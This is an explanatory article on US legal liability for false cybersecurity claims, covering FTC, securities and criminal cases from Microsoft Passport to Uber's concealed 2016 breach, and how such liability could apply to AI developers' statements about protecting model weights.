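# Legal liability for false cybersecurity claims and its use against AI developers

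## What a false security claim is, and why AI developers make security claims

A false security claim is a statement, by a company or someone speaking for it, that its computer systems are better protected than they are. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has brought cases over such statements since 2002. Investors, government buyers and criminal prosecutors have since brought cases under other laws. Lawmakers and officials are now trying to apply the same kind of liability to AI developers' claims about how well they guard their models against theft.

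For example, the software company SolarWinds published a "Security Statement" on its website telling customers that it enforced strong password rules and limited its employees' access to sensitive systems. Meanwhile, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices statements to investors, the company's security chief was warning colleagues of a "very vulnerable state" for its critical assets. The Washington Legal Foundation (2024) dates the first of these internal warnings to August 2017, a year before SolarWinds sold shares to the public. The SEC dropped its case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Even with all the alleged weaknesses, SolarWinds would have deceived nobody if it had described them truthfully.

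### What a thief gets, and when

For an AI developer, the most valuable thing to protect is usually the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A thief who copies them gets the model without paying to train it, collect the data or do the research behind it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US policy research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent for about 750 words of output.

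The stolen copy also runs outside the developer's monitoring and usage limits, and the developer cannot recall it. A model that could help with a cyberattack would then help the thief too, so RAND treats theft as a possible matter of national security as well as a commercial loss. People worry most about foreign intelligence services. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes the chief executive of the intelligence firm Strider, who thinks that large technology companies are now targets "in the same way" as countries.

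Claims about weights are easier to test than most claims about secrets. Weights are very large files, and a developer can in principle list every copy and every person able to open it. Research know-how is much harder to track because it sits in code, documents and people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of it can leak in a brief conversation.

A training run, the computation that produces a model's weights, lasts weeks or months. The weights have to stay on working research machines throughout, and OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* identifies those machines and the credentials for accessing them as potential points of attack. Security measures added partway through a run do nothing about copies stolen earlier.

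The strongest protections also take a long time to build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, would confine training to isolated "weight enclaves". Each enclave would sit in a single building, run only approved and signed code, and have a physical limit on how fast data could leave. The buildings need special construction, and the chips need security features that manufacturers take years to develop. According to the draft, such capabilities "cannot be retrofitted on short notice", so anyone who wants assurance about the security of a new model's weights has to ask for it before training begins.

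### RAND's five levels

Developers, officials and journalists mostly discuss this protection in terms of RAND's five security levels, which are defined by the attackers a system could stop. Level 1 can likely stop amateurs. Level 2 can likely stop most professional hackers who look for easy targets and spend only moderate effort on each. Level 3 can likely stop cybercrime syndicates and the company's own disgruntled employees. Level 4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, the kind that the top countries can mount more than 100 times a year. Level 5 could plausibly stop most of the most capable states' handful of top-priority operations, but in 2024 RAND thought it was not yet achievable.

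RAND attached lists of concrete measures to each level. Level 2 includes encrypted storage and physical security keys for sensitive logins. Level 3 adds two independent layers of defence, level 4 requires four, and level 5 requires eight. RAND warned against treating these lists as something a company could certify that it meets. It said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and described judging whether a real system meets a level as "challenging and even controversial". Its experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about levels 4 and 5.

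A prosecutor would struggle to prove that "We meet level 4" is false, because honest specialists could disagree about it, whereas "Everyone who can reach the weights logs in with a physical key" is either true or false.

### Claims, attestations and inspections

AI developers make security claims partly because business customers want their data kept safe and investors want assurance that the models they are funding will not be copied. Governments want both and also worry about misuse. Many developers have also published policies that tie stronger models to stronger safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Such a policy is hard to write without some claim about how well the developer protects its model weights.

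Outsiders can rarely check an AI developer's security claims. RAND accepts that developers cannot responsibly publish everything about their defences, because the details would also help attackers. Readers therefore have to take someone's word, and developers give their assurances in quite different forms.

A marketing claim speaks to the world at large. It often carries no date and no signature, and its writer can keep it as vague as the company likes. A security attestation is a statement, usually signed by a named officer, that stated protections are in place on a stated date. The signature identifies a person who can be asked what he or she knew. The date fixes the moment at which the statement must be true, and the list of protections gives an investigator something to compare with the facts. When the officer makes such a statement about the weights before a training run begins, it is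 a pre-training attestation. (Engineers also use "attestation" for a cryptographic proof, produced by a chip, of what software it is running. That is a different thing, although an officer might rely on it.)

In an inspection, by contrast, an outsider checks the security directly. An attestation can be false on the day it is signed without anyone noticing, so its value depends on how much the signer fears the consequences of lying. Inspection would be better evidence, but the methods for inspecting AI developers are immature. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, surveyed leaders in industry, government and civil society, who ranked protocols for auditing AI companies' security seventh among the ten most important pieces of work still to be done. The gap is real, though the paper discloses that some of its contributors work for a firm that sells such audits.

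A dispute from December 2026 shows how hard it is to verify a developer's security without agreed access. The Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the ratings came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Outsiders have no good way to settle that disagreement. The ratings may well be right, but they are a weak basis for a lawsuit over any particular sentence either company has published.

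### The parts of a misrepresentation case

Suppose an officer of an AI developer signs a statement on 1 March saying that everyone who can access the upcoming model's weights must log in with a physical security key. In fact, forty engineers have an exemption. To hold the officer or the company liable, someone would have to establish most of the following.

The first requirement is a statement, which is easy to establish here. Silence can sometimes count too, if a law requires disclosure or if the omission makes the speaker's other statements misleading. In 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of crimes for concealing a data breach from the FTC.

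The statement must be false or misleading when the officer makes it. If the company granted the exemptions on 10 March, the statement of 1 March was true, and any case would have to rely on a duty to correct it.

The third part is materiality, which requires that a false statement could affect the decision of the person it was made to. For investors, the Supreme Court asks whether there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important. For government payments, the test is whether the falsehood had a natural tendency to influence the payment. Forty exemptions among fifty people with access would probably meet either test, if the security of the weights mattered to the deal at all. Forty exemptions among thousands of people might not, if some other strong safeguard covered each exemption.

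The laws differ most on the speaker's state of mind. Fraud requires scienter, which means the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. An officer who had read the list of exemptions that morning knew. One who signed without asking, after two warnings that such a list existed, was arguably reckless. One whose staff gave a careful but wrong answer was neither, and would escape a fraud charge. However, the FTC can bring a deception case without proving intent, and the SEC can bring some charges over misstatements in the sale of securities by proving only negligence.

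Private plaintiffs usually also have to show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. An investor would need to link the forty exemptions to a fall in the share price, which is hard if no one stole the weights. The SEC and the FTC do not have to show reliance or loss, so either agency could penalize a false attestation even when nothing has gone wrong, provided it finds out.

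### Fact, praise and promise

Much litigation over security statements depends on whether the company made a factual claim that can be checked. The statement about security keys is such a claim. "We take security extremely seriously" is puffery, meaning praise too vague to disprove or rely on, and courts do not treat it as a false statement.

A promise about the future, such as "We will reach level 4 before we train our next model," counts as fraud only if the speaker never meant to keep it or already knew it was impossible. Missing the target does not by itself make the promise a lie. Federal securities law also protects public companies in private lawsuits over many forward-looking statements, if the companies attach meaningful warnings about what could go wrong.

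Real policies mix the three kinds, sometimes within a sentence. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, collected examples from 2025. Google DeepMind "recommended" security "generally aligned with" RAND's levels 2 to 4, depending on the model's abilities. A recommendation is weaker than a promise, and "generally aligned with" hedges the standard itself. Anthropic said that it had put in place a standard meant to leave it "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its weights. Its claim to have adopted the standard is factual and could be checked. A case could end before trial over whether "highly protected" is a statement of fact or mere praise.

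A pre-training attestation has an extra difficulty because the weights do not exist yet. The officer can state as fact the current condition of the building, the network and the access rules, but can only promise what their condition will be when the weights appear weeks later. A loosely drafted statement could amount to a promise rather than a statement of fact, and so lose most of its force.

### Lying about security and having poor security

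Liability for false security claims depends on what a company says. Holding it liable for poor security itself requires a separate source of law. US duties to keep systems secure mostly attach to particular kinds of information, such as health records, bank customers' details and other personal data, and model weights are none of these. The FTC can also treat poor security as an unfair practice, but it must then show that the practice caused, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.

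In July 2024, the judge in the SolarWinds case rejected the SEC's argument that the company's poor security itself violated the rules on internal accounting controls. He let only the claims about the Security Statement on the company's website proceed, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance reported in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024). The law firm Morrison Foerster concluded in *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds* that a chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of a company's security, can also face liability for specific and materially misleading statements about it.

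Basing liability on false statements is practical because a court only has to compare what a company said about its security with its actual systems. The court does not have to decide how much security is enough, a question on which RAND's own experts could not agree. The weakness is that a company can avoid liability by saying less or by admitting the problem. According to Faisal, Anthropic stated in an August 2026 risk report that its security for its more capable models was not good enough, and that it treated state attackers with newly discovered software flaws as outside the scope of its safeguards. These disclosures may be alarming, but it is very hard to call them deceptive.

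A law that requires an attestation closes part of this gap, because the officer can no longer stay silent or offer only praise. It does not improve the protection itself. An officer could truthfully attest to level 2 and start the training run the next morning, unless another rule set a minimum.

Which law applies to a false statement depends largely on who received it.

| Who could be deceived | What they might do because of it | Main US law |
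|---|---|---|
| Customers | Buy the service or hand over data | FTC Act; state consumer protection laws |
| Investors | Buy or hold shares | Federal securities laws, enforced by the SEC and by investors' own lawsuits |
| Government buyers | Award a contract or pay an invoice | False Claims Act, which lets the government, or a whistleblower on its behalf, recover triple damages from those who defraud it |
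| Regulators | Close an inquiry or allow an activity | The federal crime of making false statements to the government; state laws on particular industries, now including AI |

The table has no row for the people who might suffer most from a stolen model. Someone hurt in an attack that used copied weights probably never read the developer's security statement or relied on it, so their protection depends on a regulator having asked the developer for accurate security information beforehand.

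## Security promises to consumers and investors, from 2002 onward

Microsoft launched Passport in October 1999 as a single login for many websites. An add-on, Passport Wallet, stored card numbers and addresses so that customers could shop without retyping them. Microsoft claimed on its website that Passport achieved "a high level of Web Security", that "powerful online security technology" protected it, and that customers' information was stored on secure servers in controlled facilities.

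In July 2001 a coalition of consumer groups complained to the FTC about Microsoft, which agreed to settle about a year later. In its complaint, *In the Matter of Microsoft Corporation* (2002), the FTC read Microsoft's assurances as a single implied promise that the company used measures "reasonable and appropriate under the circumstances". It alleged that Microsoft lacked reasonable procedures for preventing and detecting break-ins, checking for weaknesses and keeping the records an investigator would need.

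The FTC did not allege that anyone had broken in or stolen a card number. When the FTC announced the settlement, its chairman, Timothy Muris, said, "Even absent known security breaches, we will not wait to act." That approach matters for model weights because a developer might not discover a theft for months, if ever.

The FTC also objected to a much narrower claim, that Passport Wallet made online purchases safer. Most shoppers got the same security at a given site whether or not they used the Wallet. Anyone could check the Wallet claim by comparing two transactions, but whether Passport provided "a high level" of security was open to argument. In an interview that Microsoft published, its general counsel, Brad Smith, maintained that Passport's security had been reasonable by industry standards, although he accepted that the 1999 level was no longer enough. No court settled the disagreement,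 and Microsoft admitted no violation.

The settlement barred Microsoft from misrepresenting its practices again. The company also had to run a security programme and have an independent professional certify it every two years. Each later violation could cost $11,000.

### How the FTC decides that a claim is deceptive

The FTC's test for deception comes from its Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to Congress (FTC, 1983). The FTC must first show a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, but it does not have to show that the company actually misled a customer. The words of an express claim establish its meaning. If the company only implied the claim, the FTC looks at the whole document and sometimes needs outside evidence of what consumers understood.

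The FTC then considers how a reasonable consumer would understand the claim. If the company is addressing a particular group, such as doctors, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. For a security page written for corporate IT departments, that would presumably be a reasonable member of an IT department. If reasonable people could read a sentence in two ways and one of them is false, the company is liable for the false one. Fine print may not protect the company, since many people read only the headline.

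The claim must also be material to consumers' choices. The FTC presumes that express claims are material because it reasons that companies rarely advertise things they think customers don't care about. The FTC need not prove a loss, because it infers injury from materiality and considers consumers injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception.

If the developer with forty exemptions from its physical-key rule had put "everyone uses a key" on its website, the claim would be express and false, and a reasonable business customer would believe it. The developer's best defence would probably be materiality. It could argue that customers care about the safety of their own data and have little reason to mind if someone copies the model. The presumption of materiality would favour the FTC, but the argument is serious. Microsoft could not have made it, because Passport held its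 customers' own card numbers.

The FTC's test for deception does not depend on what the speaker knew. An honest mistake can mislead a customer as badly as a lie, and the FTC's basic remedy, an order to stop, does not require bad intent. Knowledge can still help the FTC's case, because the FTC presumes that a false claim was material if the seller knew or should have known it was false. The FTC also regards advertising without a reasonable basis as deceptive, which puts a company at risk if it repeats a security claim nobody has checked.

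The FTC generally does not pursue obvious exaggeration, but it defines the category narrowly. It once rejected a television antenna seller's defence that "electronic miracle" was mere puffery, because the seller's other exaggerated claims encouraged buyers to take the phrase seriously. The FTC can also pursue an opinion if the speaker does not honestly hold it, misrepresents the basis for it, or phrases it so that readers reasonably take it as fact.

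### Two limits: vague orders and missing money

The FTC has weaker power over a company's security when its case doesn't rest on what the company said. In about 2005, someone at LabMD, a laboratory that tested for cancer, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The manager had marked for sharing a folder that contained a 1,718-page file with personal details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. After LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the file to reach the FTC.

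The FTC charged LabMD with unfairness, not deception. An administrative judge dismissed the case because the FTC had not proved the substantial injury that an unfairness charge requires. The commissioners reversed that decision in 2016 and ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

Two years later, the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw the order out in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). Judge Gerald Tjoflat imagined what would happen if the FTC tried to enforce it. The agency would tell a trial judge that LabMD's programme lacked some measure, "x". LabMD's expert would testify that a reasonable programme does not need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC would testify that it does. The judge would be unable to tell from the order which expert was right, yet LabMD could face a penalty of up to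 $41,484 for each day of violation. Tjoflat held the order unenforceable because it set an "indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

The court assumed without deciding that LabMD's poor security was an unfair practice. Tjoflat suggested that the FTC could have enforced a narrow order telling LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorized programs. By the same reasoning, a judge could readily enforce an order against misstating who has access to model weights, but not an order to keep them "reasonably" safe.

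Three years after *LabMD*, the FTC lost its main way to get money from defendants. It had been suing directly in federal court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to seek a "permanent injunction". Many courts had also let it collect refunds and profits under that section. One court ordered Scott Tucker, who ran payday lending companies, to pay $1.27 billion. In *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that section 13(b) does not authorize such payments.

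The FTC can still get money for a first violation, but slowly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the agency must first win a final cease-and-desist order in its own administrative process, then bring a second case in federal court under section 19 of the Act and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". LabMD's administrative case took almost three years before any appeal. The company's state of mind therefore matters when the FTC seeks money, although it is irrelevant to whether a claim was deceptive. A company that made an honest mistake about its security could end up under an order but would probably keep its revenue.

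### What the first false claim costs, and the second

The video-calling company Zoom had told users since at least 2016 that it protected their calls with "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption". End-to-end encryption means that only the people on a call can decipher it. The FTC alleged that Zoom kept keys that could unlock its customers' meetings, and that it secured calls in part with weaker encryption than promised. Ad Law Access' *Zoom Agrees to Settle FTC's Data Security Charges* (2020) gives the actual key length as apparently 128 bits. Security claims like these are relatively easy to disprove, because key access and key length are matters of technical fact.

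Zoom's user base grew from 10 million in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020, while the claims were still in circulation, but when the FTC announced the settlement in November 2020, it listed no payment. Zoom had to run a security programme, undergo an outside assessment every two years and stop misrepresenting its security, with a penalty of up to $43,280 for each later violation. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. The Supreme Court did not decide *AMG* until April 2021, so that ruling cannot explain why Zoom paid nothing.

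GoDaddy, which hosts websites for about five million customers, got similar terms in 2025. It had advertised "award-winning security" and, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Brings Enforcement Action Against GoDaddy for Cybersecurity Failures*, "24/7 threat monitoring". The FTC alleged that GoDaddy failed to monitor for threats and did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. Intruders got into customers' websites and data several times between 2019 and 2022.

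The monitoring claim is specific enough to be literally false. "Award-winning" is harder to call false, since a company with terrible security could still have won an award. As it had with Microsoft, the FTC focused on the overall message that GoDaddy used reasonable security. GoDaddy settled, so again no court decided whether that reading was fair.

The FTC finalized its order against GoDaddy on 21 May 2025 (MLex, *US FTC finalizes order with GoDaddy over data security failures*, 2025). The announced terms again included no payment, but they barred GoDaddy from misrepresenting its compliance with any security programme sponsored by a government, an industry body or a standard-setting organization. An AI developer under a similar order could face penalties for falsely claiming to meet a published standard.

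In December 2025 the FTC proposed a settlement with Illusory Systems, whose product, Nomad, moved cryptocurrency between blockchains. The company had promoted Nomad as "security-first". The FTC alleged that Illusory released inadequately tested code in 2022, after which thieves took about $186 million. Illusory agreed to return recovered funds to its customers, so the FTC can still get refunds after *AMG* if a company consents.

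Breaking an existing order is far more expensive. In 2011 the FTC ordered Twitter not to misrepresent its privacy and security practices. Twitter later asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then let advertisers use them to target ads. In May 2022 the FTC announced that Twitter would pay a $150 million penalty. The practice affected more than 140 million users, according to Axios' *Twitter to pay $150M for violating FTC privacy order* (2022), so the penalty was about a dollar per affected user.

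The Department of Justice's *Twitter Agrees with DOJ and FTC to Pay $150 Million Civil Penalty* shows that Twitter's deception was about how it used the contact details, not how well it guarded them. The case is still a fair guide to the cost of a repeat offence, because the 2011 order covered claims about both use and security. The FTC has no authority to fine a company for a first violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe* (2022), which explains the gap between Twitter's bill and Zoom's. For the same reason, the FTC's 2026 investigation of AI companies may matter most for any orders that result.

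### How the FTC reached Drizly's chief executive

In January 2023, the FTC issued an order that personally named James Cory Rellas, a co-founder and the chief executive of the alcohol delivery company Drizly. A company can treat an FTC order as a business expense, but an executive may take one more seriously when it names him.

In April 2018, Drizly gave an executive access to its code on GitHub for a one-day programming event and never removed it. The executive's password had seven characters, he had used it elsewhere, and he had not turned on multi-factor authentication. In July 2020 an intruder logged in with the reused password, found keys to Drizly's cloud systems stored alongside the code, and took records of 2.5 million customers. Drizly learned of the theft from media reports that the data was for sale.

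Drizly had already had a warning in 2018, when another employee posted cloud login details publicly on GitHub and outsiders used the company's servers to mine cryptocurrency. That same year, the FTC publicized very similar weaknesses in its complaint against Uber. The complaint followed an investigation from which Uber's security chief had concealed a breach.

The FTC charged Drizly with unfair security practices and deceptive statements (*In the Matter of Drizly, LLC*). Drizly's privacy policy had promised "commercially reasonable security practices such as 128-bit encryption, firewalls and SSL" (SSL encrypts web connections). The FTC argued that the policy implied appropriate safeguards overall, which Drizly lacked. It did not say that the firewalls were missing. A list of true details can therefore support a deception charge if it leaves a false general impression.

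The FTC named Rellas because he had "the authority to control, or participated in," the company's security practices. Almost any chief executive would meet that standard, since the job carries authority over almost everything in a company. The FTC also noted that he had hired senior executives for finance, legal affairs, marketing and several other functions, but none for security. However, in its Federal Register analysis (2022), the FTC attributes the poor security to both Rellas and Drizly, and the misrepresentations in the privacy policies to the company. *Drizly* is therefore weaker authority for punishing an executive over a false statement than it first appears.

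As the FTC described it, the order requires Rellas to set up a security programme at any future company that collects information from more than 25,000 people, if he is its majority owner, its chief executive or a senior officer responsible for security. Commissioner Christine Wilson supported the case against Drizly but dissented from naming Rellas. He and the company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court reviewed the FTC's theory in this case either.

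### What investors have won and lost

Investors can seek money for a company's first false statement, even without an earlier order. They mostly sue under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud. Part (b) forbids untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make a company's statements misleading.

In return, investors have to prove scienter. Since 1995 Congress has also required them to state specific facts supporting a "strong inference" of scienter at the start of a case, usually before they can see the company's internal documents. Many suits fail at this stage. A judge who lets a suit continue has found only that the investors' allegations would amount to fraud if true, not that the company lied. Companies often settle after such a ruling.

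The credit-reporting company Equifax failed to get its investors' lawsuit dismissed early. It had told investors that it had "a highly sophisticated data information network" with "advanced security, protections and redundancies". In 2017 hackers stole data on about 147 million people through a software flaw for which a fix was available. Investors alleged that Equifax had left sensitive data unencrypted and used "admin" as both the username and password for one portal.

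In January 2019 Judge Thomas Thrash, of the federal court in Atlanta, let the claims over Equifax's cybersecurity statements go ahead. Equifax had used the words "advanced" and "sophisticated" to describe the actual state of its systems, and the investors alleged facts that were close to the opposite. Another judge might have called such vague words puffery. Thrash kept the company and its former chief executive in the case but dismissed three other executives, because the investors had not adequately alleged that they had the necessary state of mind. Equifax later settled for $149 million.

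In March 2018, Google found that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users over about three years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, got into trouble for telling investors in its next two quarterly reports that there had been "no material changes" to the risks it had described earlier. Those included the risk that a privacy or security failure might hurt the business.

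The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 2021 that those two reports could be misleading. A warning that something could happen may deceive investors if managers know it already has. Google had fixed the bug before the reports came out, but the court did not think the fix made three years of exposure immaterial. It rejected the investors' claims over Alphabet's other statements. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle the case.

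Marriott won a superficially similar case. The hotel company bought its rival Starwood in 2016 without knowing that hackers were already inside Starwood's reservation system. Marriott discovered them in September 2018 and disclosed the breach that November, initially estimating that it affected up to 500 million guests. Investors sued over Marriott's statements, including one that the integrity and protection of data was "critical to us".

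The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland and neighbouring states, upheld the dismissal of the suit in 2022. The court found that Marriott made no claim about the quality of its defences when it called data protection critical to its business, and the investors themselves agreed that it was critical. Marriott's privacy notices had said only that the company would seek to use reasonable measures, and they warned that no system was completely secure. Marriott's warnings about future attacks were easier to defend than Alphabet's because for most of the period Marriott had not known about the intruders.

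The CrowdStrike suit shows how much the scienter requirement can matter. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Investors cited a call that March on which the company's chief executive, George Kurtz, described its software as "validated, tested and certified". In January 2026 Judge Robert Pitman, of the federal court in Austin, dismissed the suit. He thought that two other statements, about meeting federal government requirements, might have been false or misleading, but the investors had not alleged enough facts to suggest an intent to defraud, which the FTC's test does not require.

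### Opinions and silence

A careful lawyer might respond to the Equifax ruling by putting "we believe" in front of every claim about security. The Supreme Court addressed that tactic in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later sued the company over payments from drug manufacturers.

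Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. A statement of opinion is false if the speaker does not hold the opinion, or if the statement contains an untrue factual claim. For example, "We believe our vault is the safest because it has two independent locks" is false if the vault has only one lock.

An honest opinion can also mislead by omission. Investors reasonably assume that a company has a proper basis for a formal opinion. If a company says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer, or has ignored its lawyers' contrary advice, the statement may be misleading even if the managers sincerely believe it. Kagan added that investors do not expect every fact to support an opinion, so one junior employee's dissent would not normally make it misleading. *Omnicare* concerned the law on documents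 for selling new securities, which does not require scienter, but lower courts have widely applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

This is helpful for security claims because many of them are judgements. "We believe our defences would stop a criminal gang" is an opinion, but it would be misleading if the company had never tested those defences, or if it left out that testers imitating a gang had broken in the week before.

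In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), even if another SEC rule requires disclosure. Investors had complained that a company with a large oil-storage business broke such a rule by not telling them how a coming international limit on sulphur in ship fuel could hurt it. Rule 10b-5(b) does cover half-truths, meaning statements that mislead because of what they omit. Justice Sonia Sotomayor illustrated the difference by comparing a child who does not tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them that he had dessert.

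The SEC can still enforce its disclosure rules, and investors can sue over some omissions from documents used to sell new securities. But under *Macquarie*, an AI developer that never mentions the security of its weights is generally safer from a Rule 10b-5(b) suit than one that describes it misleadingly.

### Telling a risky claim from a safe one

A practical way to judge a security statement is to compare it with what people inside the company knew when they made it. The statement is risky if it describes a particular safeguard, the current state of the systems or a past event and the facts contradict it, but much less risky if it expresses only a value or an aim. Investors must also prove scienter, which the FTC does not have to do. The FTC's cases against Microsoft and GoDaddy show that it will pursue vaguer language than many judges would accept in a fraud suit.

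The table applies this to an AI developer, assuming that the point is material to the audience.

| What the developer says | What is true that day | Investor fraud suit | FTC deception case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We care deeply about protecting our weights" | Its security is poor | Very likely fails | Weak, unless other claims add to the impression |
| "Everyone who can open the weights uses a physical key" | Forty people do not, and the speaker knows it | Strong | Strong |
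| The same sentence | Forty people do not, but a careful check missed them | Fails for lack of scienter | Possible |
| "Someone could steal our weights" | Managers know that someone already has | Strong | Strong |
| "We believe our defences would stop a criminal gang" | The speaker has just read a test report showing the opposite | Strong | Strong |
| Nothing at all | Its security is poor | Fails under Rule 10b-5(b) | Weak, unless the silence itself misleads customers |

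## Uber's security chief and the crime of concealing a breach, 2014 to 2026

A company that says nothing about its security is fairly safe from an investor fraud suit, but staying silent is much riskier once a federal agency has asked about it. In October 2022, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, of crimes he committed while hiding a data breach from the FTC. He was probably the first security executive to face criminal charges over the handling of a breach, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023).

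### What the FTC had asked

In May 2014 a hacker found a key to Uber's cloud storage in code that someone had posted publicly on GitHub. The hacker used it to download the names and driver's licence numbers of about 50,000 Uber drivers. Uber told the FTC about the breach in February 2015. The agency then began to investigate the company's security and its allegedly deceptive statements about that security, so the inquiry started much like those that led to the Zoom and GoDaddy settlements.

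Uber hired Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor and founding member of a unit that handled computer hacking, in April 2015. In May 2015 the FTC sent Uber a formal demand for information, according to an affidavit by the FBI agent Mario Scussel attached to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Summons in a Criminal Case* (2020). The FTC asked for details of any breach "or suspected breach", which it defined as any unauthorized access to Uber's systems or to the personal information in its files. The demand covered the period from January 2014 until Uber had fully complied, so Uber would have to report another breach if one happened while the inquiry was open.

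Sullivan and one of his staff supervised Uber's written answers of September 2015. According to one answer, Uber had encrypted all new database backup files since August 2014. Sullivan gave FTC staff a presentation on Uber's security in March 2016 and testified under oath on 4 November 2016. He explained how keys left in code could expose a company's data and took questions about the encryption answer.

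In March 2026, Sullivan's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* maintains that nobody has ever accused him of being untruthful in the presentation or the testimony, and that Uber's in-house lawyers were in charge of responding to the FTC. The prosecution focused on what he did after he testified.

### The second breach and the $100,000 payment

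On 14 November 2016, ten days after the testimony, Sullivan received an email from someone who claimed to have copied Uber's database. Hackers had in fact used stolen credentials to enter Uber's private GitHub account in October and found keys to the same cloud storage. They downloaded unencrypted records on about 57 million users and drivers, including some 600,000 licence numbers, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*.

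Sullivan's team noticed the resemblance to the 2014 breach almost at once. In a shared document tracking the response, someone noted that Sullivan had just testified "on this specific topic". Sullivan commented that the news might "play very badly based on previous assertions", and a witness at the trial explained that this meant assertions to the FTC. According to the document, staff explaining the sudden security work to colleagues should begin with "This investigation does not exist."

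The hackers wanted at least $100,000. Uber's bug bounty programme paid outsiders for finding and reporting security flaws, usually up to $10,000. Its published terms ruled out using a cloud key to copy user data. Craig Clark, a lawyer on Sullivan's team, testified that Sullivan asked him, "How can we fit this into bug bounty?" Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through the programme on 8 December 2016, before it knew who they were.

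In return, the hackers signed non-disclosure agreements that Sullivan had helped draft. They promised not to discuss the incident with anyone, although Uber's normal terms let researchers write publicly about a flaw once the company had fixed it and paid them. They also stated that they "did not take or store any data", which Sullivan knew was false. Clark testified that he pointed out the error and that Sullivan told him the wording would stay. Uber identified two hackers in January 2017 and had them sign again under their real names.

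Anyone who later read these agreements would have thought that Uber had rewarded helpful researchers. The agreements also did little to protect the data. Scussel reports that the two hackers never told Uber about a third person they had enlisted, who had his own copy of the data. One of the two, Brandon Glover, later admitted that he did not know whether that person had deleted his copy. A developer that paid a thief to delete stolen model weights would have the same trouble checking that every copy was gone.

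### What Sullivan told the FTC and his new boss

On 20 December 2016 Sullivan received a draft of Uber's next answers to the FTC, which repeated the claim that Uber had encrypted all new database backups since August 2014. He replied that the company could present "a pretty compelling narrative" and did not mention the breach. In April 2017 he also approved a letter to the FTC, writing "Letter looks ok to me." In it, Uber asked the agency to close its investigation, partly on the grounds that the company had greatly improved the protection of the storage system from which hackers had just stolen data.

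Judge Margaret McKeown of the Ninth Circuit wrote in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025) that Sullivan left old statements to the FTC uncorrected and approved new ones claiming that Uber encrypted its stored private data, even though the breach had shown that some of it was unencrypted.

The two sides disagree about how many people at Uber knew about the breach. Prosecutors say Sullivan hid it from every lawyer working on the FTC inquiry, including the general counsel. His lawyers say 31 other employees knew of the incident, including the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, who approved the payment, and the in-house lawyer who managed the FTC inquiry. The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as knowing. Scussel found some evidence that the general counsel had heard of a security incident by April 2017, but none that the general counsel knew how the hackers got in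 or what they took.

In September 2017, Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, asked for an account of the incident. Sullivan's staff drafted a summary saying that the hackers had reached storage containing potentially all rider and driver data, and that they still had Uber's data when they contacted the company. Sullivan changed the summary to say that the hackers had accessed "some rider and driver data" and removed the admission that they had taken any. He also wrote, falsely, that Uber had paid only after learning who the hackers were.

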